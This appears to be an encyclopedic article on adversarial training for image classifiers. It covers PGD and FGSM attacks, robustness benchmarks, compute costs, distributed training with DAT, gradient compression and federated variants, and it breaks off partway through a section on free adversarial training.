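# Distributed and self-progressing adversarial training: scaling robust training to large models and datasets

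## What adversarial training does and why it is expensive

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attack alters each training input, within set limits, to push the model towards a wrong answer, and the model then learns from the altered input. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and most of the evidence still comes from them. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up under determined attack, but it is slow because producing the altered inputs takes several times as much computing as learning from them.

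### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, within set limits, so that the model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They shifted every input value by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the altered copy a gibbon, though a person sees no difference between the two. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), still uses this example to introduce the subject.

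Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attack raises every input that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so changes that are too small to see, but all shift the sum in the same direction, add up to a large change in the output.

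Random noise of the same size has very little effect, because the effects of its changes to individual pixels mostly cancel. Noise takes almost no computation to produce, while an attack takes much more. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples. A network trained on random noise still misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. The training inputs have to come from an attack on the current model, so a new attack is needed every time the model changes.

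### The objective and the attack

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a different quantity in its place:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

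In the formula, x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and δ the change made by the attack. The condition under "max" limits the change to each pixel value to at most ε, the perturbation budget. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted change that raises the loss L the most. 𝔼 averages this worst loss over the data, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that make the average small. If the worst loss on an image is close to zero, no change within the budget can fool the model on that image. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses this objective unchanged.

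Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximate attack. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one step of the full size ε in the direction that raises the loss. The standard choice since 2017 is projected gradient descent with K steps (PGD-K), which takes several smaller steps and corrects its direction each time:

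$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The example below shows one step with the settings Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The budget is 8 and the step size α is 2, both on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values.

1. The network processes the current version of the image, and the attack computes the loss against the correct label.
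2. The attack computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. Ordinary training asks how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The attack holds the weights still and asks the same about each pixel value.
3. It keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, plus or minus. When the limit applies to every pixel separately, moving each one by the full step in its harmful direction raises the loss fastest, as long as the loss behaves roughly like a straight line nearby.
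4. It moves every pixel value by 2 in the direction of its sign.
5. It projects the result back into the budget (the Π in the formula). If a pixel value was 100 in the original photograph, it must stay between 92 and 108. A value that has just moved from 107 to 109 goes back to 108.

PGD-7 repeats this seven times from a random starting point inside the budget. The network then takes one ordinary training step on the final image with its correct label.

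This procedure finds a harmful perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same images from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The attack reached many different perturbations, but they were about equally harmful, so one run per image is enough for training. Danskin's theorem supports the weight updates. For smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction for changing the weights that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but in practice the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

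### Measuring robustness

Adversarially trained models are evaluated on clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs they classify correctly, and robust accuracy, the share they still classify correctly under attack. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack and its budget are stated. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20.

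Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run attacks and report the model's accuracy on the attacked inputs. This figure is an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more inputs.

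Weak attacks therefore make defences look more robust than they are, and this happened with many published defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed test made up of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, which helps against gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail even though the model is not robust. Croce and Hein ran the test on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

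Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, on this test. It fixes the budgets at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submission themselves. It excludes models that choose their answers partly at random, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop at prediction time, because standard attacks fail on them whether or not they are robust. If another attack beats AutoAttack on an entry, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure.

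Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared RobustBench entries with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. Clean accuracy was on average 7.9 percentage points lower for the 41 CIFAR-10 entries with an exact match, and 8.5 points lower for the 30 ImageNet entries.

A widely used training loss turns this exchange into a setting that the developer can choose. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts. One is its ordinary error. The other comes from inputs that the model gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change carries them across. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

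$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\;+\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x. The second penalizes changes in the prediction f(x) when the attack replaces x with x′. The weight 1/λ, which later papers often write as β, sets how much the penalty counts. On CIFAR-10, with a mid-sized network and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), a weight of 0.1 gave 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% robust accuracy against PGD-20. A weight of 1 gave 87.0% and 44.7%, and a weight of 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 was a poor trade, because it lost more than five points of clean accuracy to gain about six of robust accuracy. The penalty compares two predictions without using the correct label, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

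### Counting the cost

Training a network on a batch of images takes a forward pass, which computes the outputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each step of PGD needs its own forward and backward pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with PGD-K takes roughly K+1 times as much computation as ordinary training, with K pairs of passes for the attack and one for updating the weights. For PGD-10, that is roughly eleven times as much.

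The factor of eleven is somewhat too high, because an attack step needs the gradient for the image only and can skip the gradient for the weights, so its backward pass takes less compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures compute in forward passes. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes about two. The paper's own training method, PGD-10 with the TRADES loss, takes 27, which is nine times as much as an ordinary step. The attack accounts for twenty of these, the clean prediction that the attack compares against for one, the outputs in the loss for two, and a final backward pass over both clean and attacked images for four.

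The same compute estimates give (2K+3)/3 for PGD training without TRADES. The table compares this figure and the simple K+1 rule with the training times that Shafahi and colleagues reported.

| Training attack | K+1 rule | Count in forward passes | Measured time, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 (CIFAR-100) |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 (CIFAR-10), 6.4 (CIFAR-100) |
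| PGD-10 | 11 | 7.7 | no timing |

The measured ratios fall between the two counts each time. Much of the spread comes from whether the code skips the weight gradients during the attack, whether it reuses the clean prediction, and how much time it spends on work other than the passes. PGD-10 can reasonably be expected to take eight to eleven times as long as standard training, and more steps take proportionally longer.

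PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10 took about four days on a single graphics processor of the time. For ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues noted that earlier teams had used 53 and 128 processors at once. Faster hardware shortens both adversarial and ordinary training, so the ratio between them stays the same. That ratio understates the extra compute, because robust training also calls for a larger network, which takes more compute even with ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

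Data parallelism is the usual way to speed up a large training run. Each machine keeps a full copy of the weights and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The machines then average their gradients, through a central server or by direct exchange, and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. Adversarial training suits this approach because the perturbation for an image depends only on that image and the current weights, so a machine can run all its attack steps without contacting the others. The machines exchange gradients only once per update. For a network of 25 million weights, the gradient is 100 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. However, if each of M machines handles as many images as one machine did before, the batch becomes M times larger and the model gets only 1/M as many updates from the same data. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural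 Networks at Scale* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presents DAT, a method designed to address this problem.

### Five ways of meeting the cost

DAT keeps the full attack and spreads it over many machines. Other researchers reduce the computation each attack needs. Shafahi and colleagues use one backward pass for both the image and the weights, and Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, return to a single step from a random start. Attack schedules start with weak attacks and strengthen them as the model learns. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) surveys these schedules as curriculum-based training. Two-stage training uses most of its computation on a weak attack over a far larger collection of images, then finishes with a short stage that uses the strong attack. Self-Progressing Robust Training (SPROUT)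 is attack-free. It adjusts the training labels as the model learns instead of generating adversarial examples.

Supporters of these methods disagree on whether robustness gained with little compute holds up against strong attacks, and whether robust accuracy keeps rising with more compute and data or levels off. They also disagree on whether methods developed for images, where the attack budget limits changes to pixel values, work for language models, whose input is text.

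## Spreading the full attack over many machines

The most direct way to shorten adversarial training is to run the same attack on more machines. This requires more hardware but keeps multi-step PGD, whose results have held up well under later testing. A single-step attack takes far less computation, but networks trained with one sometimes lose their resistance to stronger attacks partway through training.

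This approach suits long attacks especially well. The machines exchange only gradients, whose size depends on the network and not on the length of the attack, so going from four attack steps to thirty adds a lot of computation but no communication.

Dividing the work among machines does not weaken the attack. The average of the machines' gradients is essentially the gradient that one machine would compute on the combined batch. Most of the difficulty comes from the larger batch.

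### The first runs on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, far more than the datasets first used for adversarial training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on 50 machines with 32 images each, so every update used 1,600 images. Their attack took a single step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. They replaced half of the images in each group of 32 with attacked versions. They also drew the budget at random for each image, up to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget.

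Accuracy against the same one-step attack at 16/255 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. The gain almost disappeared under an iterative version of the attack. At 16/255, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues then tried training on iterative attacks, which took much more computing, lowered clean accuracy significantly and did not make the network robust. They suspected the network was too small.

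Two years later Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD training on ImageNet with 53 machines, each with one graphics processor (GPU). Every update combined gradients from 50 of them, and the other three served as backups. Another 17 machines acted as parameter servers, which store the weights and collect the gradients. Training took about six days.

They also tried asynchronous updates, in which each machine sends its gradient as soon as it is ready. Training converged poorly because other machines had already changed the weights by the time a gradient arrived. Adversarial training probably makes this worse because computing the attack keeps each machine working from an old copy of the weights for longer. In later large runs, including DAT, all machines update together.

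Kannan and colleagues used PGD training on a mix of clean and attacked images and reached a robust accuracy of 3.9% at 16/255, measured against the most damaging of several attacks with up to ten steps. The best earlier defence had reached 1.5%. Adding a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on a clean image and its attacked copy raised robust accuracy to 27.9%, a figure that other researchers later disputed.

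The first strong result came from Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained only on attacked images, using 128 GPUs with 32 images each, for a batch of 4,096. The attack was PGD-30 with a budget of 16 and a step size of 1 on the pixel scale. Training for 110 epochs (passes through the training data) took 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152, image classifiers with 101 and 152 layers.

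ResNet-152 reached 52.5% robust accuracy against PGD-10 and 39.2% against PGD-2000. Doubling the attack from 1,000 to 2,000 steps made little difference, so a longer attack would probably have given similar results. Clean accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 78.9% for the same network after ordinary training. Xie and colleagues also added blocks that smooth out noise in the network's internal features. The blocks raised robust accuracy to 55.7% against PGD-10 and 42.6% against PGD-2000, and clean accuracy to 65.3%.

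Both ImageNet studies from 2018 used targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong class. ImageNet has many classes that are hard to tell apart, such as similar dog breeds, and Kannan and colleagues followed earlier researchers in treating confusion among them as unimportant. Networks resist targeted attacks more easily than untargeted ones, which may end in any wrong class, so the studies' figures are not comparable with results against untargeted attacks, such as those on RobustBench.

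The two studies used similar amounts of GPU time, 300 GPU-days (50 GPUs for six days) and 277 GPU-days (128 GPUs for 52 hours), although Xie and colleagues had faster GPUs. Yet plain PGD training gave 3.9% in one study and 52.5% in the other, so scale alone clearly did not explain the result. It is hard to say which change mattered most, because the network, the number of attack steps, the learning-rate schedule and the share of clean images all differed.

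### How DAT works

Zhang and colleagues built DAT to study distributed adversarial training itself, with both full and single-step attacks. Each of M machines, called workers, holds its own part of the training data.

1. Each worker draws a batch from its own data and attacks every image in it, using PGD or a single step.
2. The worker computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, averaged over its batch.
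3. If the developer wants to save communication, the worker compresses this gradient to fewer bits per weight. It then sends the gradient out.
4. A central server averages the M gradients and sends the result back, which it can also compress. Alternatively, the workers do without a server and pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, adding to them as they go, until each one has the full average.
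5. Every worker applies the same update to its copy of the weights, using a separate learning rate for each layer.

The quantity that all of this minimises is

$$\Psi(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta)+\Phi_i(\theta)\big]$$

Here ℓ_i is the ordinary loss on worker i's data, Φ_i is the worst-case loss on the same data, and λ is the weight on the ordinary loss. If λ is zero and Φ_i uses the usual classification loss, this is the objective of Mądry and colleagues, divided among M machines. If Φ_i is the TRADES penalty instead, the workers can also train on unlabelled images.

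The main experiment trained ResNet-50, which has about 25.6 million weights, on ImageNet for 30 epochs against PGD-4. The perturbation budget was 2/255, half of what RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The baseline used one machine with six GPUs and a batch size of 512 images. The distributed runs used six such machines, linked by ordinary one-gigabit Ethernet, with a combined batch size of 3,072.

### The loss from larger batches

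Thirty epochs of ImageNet training give about 75,000 updates at a batch size of 512, but only about 12,500 at 3,072.

When Zhang and colleagues distributed PGD training over six machines without adapting anything else, clean accuracy fell from 62.70% to 57.09%. Robust accuracy fell from 40.38% to 34.02% against PGD-10 and from 37.46% to 30.98% against AutoAttack.

To make up for fewer updates, each update has to be larger. Raising a single learning rate for the whole network does not work well, because the ratio between the gradient and the weights differs from layer to layer. A rate that suits one layer makes another overshoot. DAT borrows a remedy from large-batch ordinary training, the layerwise adaptive learning rate:

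$$\theta_{t+1,i}=\theta_{t,i}-\eta_t\,\tau\big(\|\theta_{t,i}\|\big)\,\frac{u_{t,i}}{\|u_{t,i}\|},\qquad \tau(z)=\min\{\max\{z,\,c_l\},\,c_u\}$$

In the formula, θ_{t,i} stands for the weights of layer i at update t, and u_{t,i} is the change the optimiser proposes to make to them. These experiments used the LAMB optimiser, which computes that change from a running average of recent gradients, scaled by their recent size. Dividing u_{t,i} by its length keeps only its direction. The step then has length η_t × τ, where η_t is a learning rate shared by all layers and τ is the overall size of the layer's weights, limited to between c_l and c_u. Zhang and colleagues set c_l to 0 and c_u to 10.

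Suppose η_t is 0.01. A layer whose weights have length 5 moves by 0.05, or 1% of its length, whatever the size of its gradient. A layer of length 0.5 also moves by 1%. A layer of length 40 hits the ceiling and moves by 0.1, or 0.25%. Because no layer can move far relative to its own weights, the shared learning rate can safely be higher.

The table gives results for the full attack and for a single-step attack, with and without the layerwise rule.

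| Training | Machines | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 at 2/255 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack at 2/255 | Seconds per epoch | Of which communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 62.70% | 40.38% | 37.46% | 6,022 | none |
| PGD, distributed, no layerwise rule | 6 | 57.09% | 34.02% | 30.98% | 1,932 | 865 |
| DAT with PGD | 6 | 63.75% | 38.45% | 36.04% | 1,960 | 898 |
| FGSM | 1 | 58.99% | 40.78% | 37.18% | 1,544 | none |
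| FGSM, distributed, no layerwise rule | 6 | 55.04% | 35.03% | 32.16% | 1,080 | 863 |
| DAT with FGSM | 6 | 58.02% | 40.27% | 36.02% | 1,109 | 859 |

With the layerwise rule, PGD training on six machines recovered 4.4 of the 6.4 points of robust accuracy it had lost. Clean accuracy ended about a point higher than on a single machine, so part of the remaining gap may be a shift along the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The figures are means of three runs. Robust accuracy varied between runs by about 0.5 points with PGD and about 1.5 with FGSM, so the two-point gap for PGD is probably real.

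The rule still needs tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried five starting values for the learning rate, from 0.01 to 0.4. For values above 0.2, they first raised the rate gradually over five warm-up epochs. They also had to drop the cyclic learning rate, a schedule that raises and then lowers the rate and normally speeds up single-step training, because large batches leave too few updates for it to work. In a direct comparison, single-step DAT kept more of its accuracy than the large-batch recipe of Xie and colleagues as the number of machines grew.

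More training data also eases the problem, because it gives more updates per epoch. Zhang and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and trained Wide ResNet-28-10, a standard network for this dataset, on 12 single-GPU machines with a combined batch of 1,536. The network reached 89.37% clean accuracy and 58.35% robust accuracy against AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Small-batch training of the same network with the same kind of extra data had reached 89.69% and 59.53%, so the large batch lowered robust accuracy by about one percentage point.

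Some kinds of robust training need large batches. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, and a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result. Training such a classifier works better with many noisy copies of each image, but each copy enlarges the batch. Only one or two copies per image are practical on one machine, while DAT allowed 20. On CIFAR-10, at the lower of two noise levels, the share of images with a guaranteed correct answer for changes with a total (Euclidean) size of up to 0.4 rose by 0.5 to 2.2 points, a modest gain for ten times the data per update.

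### How much time six machines save

An epoch of PGD training took 6,022 seconds on one machine and 1,960 on six, a 3.1-fold speed-up. Communication took up 898 of the 1,960 seconds, and without it the speed-up would have been 5.67-fold, close to the ideal six. Over 30 epochs, total training time fell from about 50 hours to about 16.

A simple formula describes the pattern. If an epoch takes T₁ seconds on one machine and communication takes C seconds on M machines, then

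$$\text{speed-up}\approx\frac{T_1}{T_1/M+C}$$

For PGD this gives a speedup of 3.2, close to the measured 3.1. For single-step training, where T₁ is only 1,544 seconds, it gives 1.4, which matches the measurement. In the single-step run on six machines, exchanging gradients took 859 of the 1,109 seconds in each epoch.

The formula also shows why a strong attack benefits more from extra machines. PGD-30 training takes the equivalent of 63 forward passes per image, and PGD-4 takes 11. If epoch time grew in proportion, one machine would need about 34,500 seconds per epoch for PGD-30, and six machines would be about 5.2 times faster even over slow Ethernet. This fits the run by Xie and colleagues, in which 30 attack steps made communication a small part of the total. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also reports a large drop in PGD-7 training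 time from two to eight GPUs.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on six machines of a high-performance cluster, with fast links between the machines and between the GPUs inside each machine. The faster links cut communication from 898 seconds per epoch to 15. If the computing time stayed the same, an epoch would take about 1,077 seconds, 5.6 times faster than on one machine. Robust accuracy was 38.55% and clean accuracy 63.43%, practically the same as over Ethernet.

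Spreading training over more machines shortens it but doesn't reduce the GPU-hours used, so it saves no money for anyone who pays by the GPU-hour. An epoch of PGD training used about 10 GPU-hours on one machine and nearly 20 on six machines connected by Ethernet, because the GPUs sat idle while gradients were sent between machines. With the fast connection, six machines would use a little under 11.

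The single-step results further weaken the case for spreading the full attack over many machines. One machine with FGSM needed 1,544 seconds per epoch, less time than six machines took with PGD. Its robust accuracy was also higher, at 40.78% against PGD-10 and 37.18% against AutoAttack, compared with 38.45% and 36.04% for DAT with PGD.

The case for distributing the full attack then rests on two other points, clean accuracy and stability. Clean accuracy was 63.75% with DAT and 58.99% with single-step training, which is a large drop. Robust accuracy varied about three times as much between distributed runs with single-step training. The 2/255 budget is also a mild test, because single-step training tends to fail at larger budgets. The ImageNet table does not show how the methods compare at 4/255 or 8/255.

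### Compressing the gradients

Because communication takes almost half of the time, DAT reduces the number of bits that workers send. It rounds each entry of the gradient to one of s = 2^b levels, where b is the number of bits. The levels lie between zero and the norm of the whole gradient, which the worker sends separately. DAT rounds each entry up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average rounded value equals the original entry.

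For example, 8 bits give 256 levels. If a gradient has length 10 and one of its entries is 0.3, dividing the entry by the length gives 0.03, which is 7.68 on the scale of 256 levels. The worker rounds this to 8 with probability 0.68 and to 7 with probability 0.32. The receiving machine decodes it as 0.3125 or 0.273, which averages to exactly 0.3 under those probabilities. With 8 bits per weight and one more for its sign, the gradient of ResNet-50 shrinks from 102 megabytes to about 29.

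The next table gives the accuracies after training with each level of compression. "Both ways" means the server also compresses the average it sends back.

| Bits per weight | Clean, DAT with PGD | Robust (PGD-10), DAT with PGD | Communication per epoch, DAT with PGD | Clean, DAT with FGSM | Robust (PGD-10), DAT with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63.75% | 38.45% | 898 s | 58.02% | 40.27% |
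| 16 | 61.77% | 38.40% | 850 s | 54.71% | 39.29% |
| 8 | 56.53% | 37.90% | 592 s | 50.11% | 36.38% |
| 8, both ways | 53.09% | 34.59% | 1,091 s | 48.27% | 33.20% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that 8-bit compression lowered the robust accuracy of PGD training by only 0.55 points, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 7.2 points. It shortened each epoch by 306 seconds, about a sixth. Compressing to 16 bits halved the data the machines sent but saved only 48 seconds per epoch, and it still lowered clean accuracy by two points. Single-step training lost more accuracy at 8 bits, with drops of 3.9 points in robust accuracy and 7.9 in clean accuracy.

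With compression in both directions, the machines sent the least data of any setting, but communication took longer than with no compression. That run used a central server instead of the ring, which probably explains the extra time. Given the results from the fast cluster, buying a better connection looks like a much better solution than compression, at least for a network of this size.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

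Zhang and colleagues also proved that DAT converges. With the learning rate falling in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, their theorem states that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\Psi(\theta_t)\|^2=\mathcal{O}\big(1/\sqrt{T}+\sigma/\sqrt{MB}+q(b)+\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}\big),\qquad q(b)=\min\big\{d/4^{b},\ \sqrt{d}/2^{b}\big\}$$

The left side is the average squared size of the gradient of Ψ over training. If it is close to zero, training has reached a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer lower the worst-case loss. This does not mean that the network is accurate or robust. The right side adds four sources of error, and the 𝒪 means that unknown constants multiply them.

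- 1/√T is the error from stopping after a finite number of updates.
- σ/√(MB) is the error from estimating the gradient on a sample of images. M is the number of workers, B the smallest batch on any worker, and σ measures how much the gradient varies from image to image.
- q(b) is the error from compression, for d weights and b bits.
- ε_attack is the error from an attack that stops short of the worst perturbation. A better attack makes it smaller.

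The first two terms describe the main tradeoff in DAT. Going from one machine to six, with the same batch size on each, divides the sampling error by √6, or about 2.4. At a fixed number of epochs, it also cuts T by a factor of six, from 75,000 to 12,500, which makes the error in the first term about 2.4 times larger. Whether training improves or gets worse overall depends on constants that the theorem doesn't specify, but in the experiments it got worse.

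For ResNet-50, d is 25.6 million. Up to a constant factor, the compression term is the smaller of d/4^b and √d/2^b. At 8 bits these are about 391 and 20, so the term is about 20. At 16 bits they are about 0.006 and 0.08, so it is about 0.006. After 12,500 updates, 1/√T is about 0.009. By this measure, 16-bit compression adds about as much error as stopping at 12,500 updates, and 8-bit compression adds thousands of times more.

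The rounding rule explains the jump. If all 25.6 million entries of a gradient were equal, each would be about 1/5,060 of the gradient's total length. With 8 bits, the lowest level above zero is 1/256 of that length, about twenty times higher. Rounding would then turn about 95% of the entries into zero and make the rest twenty times too large. Rounding is correct on average, but any single update is mostly noise. With 16 bits, a typical entry lies about 13 levels above zero, and rounding changes it little. The measured loss of clean accuracy is also larger at 8 bits, seven points against two at 16 bits, but this difference is far smaller than the one between 20 and 0.006.

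The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly as the weights change, and that estimates from random batches are right on average, with limited variation. Both assumptions are standard in optimisation theory. A third, much stronger assumption is that, for any given image, the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. This means that the loss curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak, so there is only one worst perturbation.

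Neural networks do not satisfy the strong concavity assumption. When Mądry and colleagues started their attack from many random points, it ended at many different perturbations with about equal losses, which a strongly concave function would not allow. Zhang and colleagues note that penalizing the perturbation's size can make the assumption hold, as in earlier work, and that they need the assumption to keep the analysis manageable. The standard PGD attack has no such penalty.

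The theorem also does not match the experiments. The detailed version of the bound divides by c_l, the floor in the layerwise learning rate, and the experiments set that floor to zero, which makes the bound infinite. A tiny positive floor would hardly change the training and would make the bound finite, but still enormous. The theorem is useful as a list of the errors and how each one shrinks, but it does not explain why DAT worked on ImageNet.

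### Data that cannot be pooled

DAT assumes that the machines belong to one owner, who can divide the data evenly among them. Hospitals, banks and phone users often cannot or will not hand over their data. In federated learning, each participant, called a client, trains on its own data and sends only the resulting weights to a server. The server averages the weights, counting clients with more data more heavily, and sends the new model back. Federated adversarial training adds an attack to each client's training. In *SAFE* (2026), a study of private brain-signal data, each client generates adversarial examples from its own data, trains on them, and sends its weights for averaging. The clients use FGSM to limit the computation on weak devices.

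DAT averages gradients after every step, so all copies of the model stay identical, whereas federated clients usually train for several passes over their own data before they average. This saves communication but lets their models drift apart. The drift is mild when the clients' data are similar, but if one client has only pictures of cats and another only pictures of trucks, one model moves towards always answering "cat" and the other towards always answering "truck", and their average may be useless.

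Participants can also attack one another. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) considers a client that turns hostile. Its model is much like everyone else's, so it can develop adversarial examples privately and then use them against other clients. The paper proves a bound on how differently the attacker's and the victim's models respond to the same adversarial example. The bound grows with the difference between the two clients' mixes of classes, so attacks should transfer best between clients with similar data.

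Training can fail when data is divided unevenly among clients. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients. With an even division, the shared model reached 66.2% clean accuracy. When each client had images of only one class, it reached 11.0%, about the same as chance. Giving every client a common set of 500 images per class raised it to 67.4%, but this requires sharing some data, which participants often want to avoid. The study's robust accuracies are less reliable because the test added random noise to the attacked images, which can disrupt the attack.

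Devices with too little memory are another obstacle. Robust training calls for a large network, and these devices have to move parts of it to and from storage during every forward and backward pass. The attack multiplies those passes. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang et al., 2024) avoids these transfers by cutting the network into modules and training them one after another. A client trains the first module with a small temporary output layer on top, then freezes it and goes on to the next. For later modules, the attack changes the previous module's output features instead of the pixels, and the server adjusts how large those changes may be.

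Tang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. About 80% of each client's images came from two classes. Training the whole network at once gave 79.7% clean accuracy and 56.8% robust accuracy against PGD-20 at 8/255. *FedProphet* gave 77.8% and 59.2%, using a fifth of the memory. Across two datasets and two mixes of devices, it was between 1.9 and 10.8 times faster, mostly because the devices no longer had to swap data with storage. Both methods worked well on quite uneven data, so the collapse that Dang and colleagues found seems to require a more extreme split of the data.

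*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lets each client end up with a different model. It freezes the 85 million pre-trained weights of ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, and adds small trainable matrices with about one million weights in total. The clients train these matrices on PGD examples and send only the matrices to the server. Each client keeps its own final classification layer, which can adapt to that client's mix of classes. In a second phase, each client picks a few layers to train further to regain clean accuracy.

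With 15 clients and uneven shares of CIFAR-10, *Lorica* reached 60.8% clean accuracy and 57.5% accuracy under PGD, while ordinary federated averaging with PGD training reached 39.3% and 42.5%. Sending one client's update took 0.8 seconds with *Lorica* instead of 15.0. For a larger model with about 300 million weights, it still took 0.8 seconds, instead of 49.9, because the small matrices *Lorica* sends hardly grow with the model. Every method compared lost accuracy as the clients' data became more uneven, but *Lorica* lost the least.

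The PGD attack in this test was not finding the worst perturbations. An unaltered image always lies within the budget, so a network's true robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy, yet the baseline scored 42.5% under PGD, three points above its clean accuracy. The advantage of *Lorica* is large enough that it probably holds under a stronger attack, but 57.5% is likely an overestimate of its robust accuracy.

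## Making each attack cheaper

Instead of adding machines, other methods cut the work in each attack, on the grounds that training does not need most of the steps.

If the loss rose in a straight line everywhere within the budget, a single full-size FGSM step would reach the worst permitted change. The loss stays close to this for long stretches of adversarial training. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with FGSM at 8/255. For more than twenty epochs, its average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above its average loss under FGSM. Then the network abruptly lost all its robustness, a failure that has shaped most later work on attacks that need less computation.

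PGD training also discards most of what it computes. With PGD-7, only the last of the eight backward passes changes the weights.

### Free adversarial training

A backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image together. Shafahi and colleagues use both:

1. Add the current perturbation, which starts at zero, to a batch of images.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
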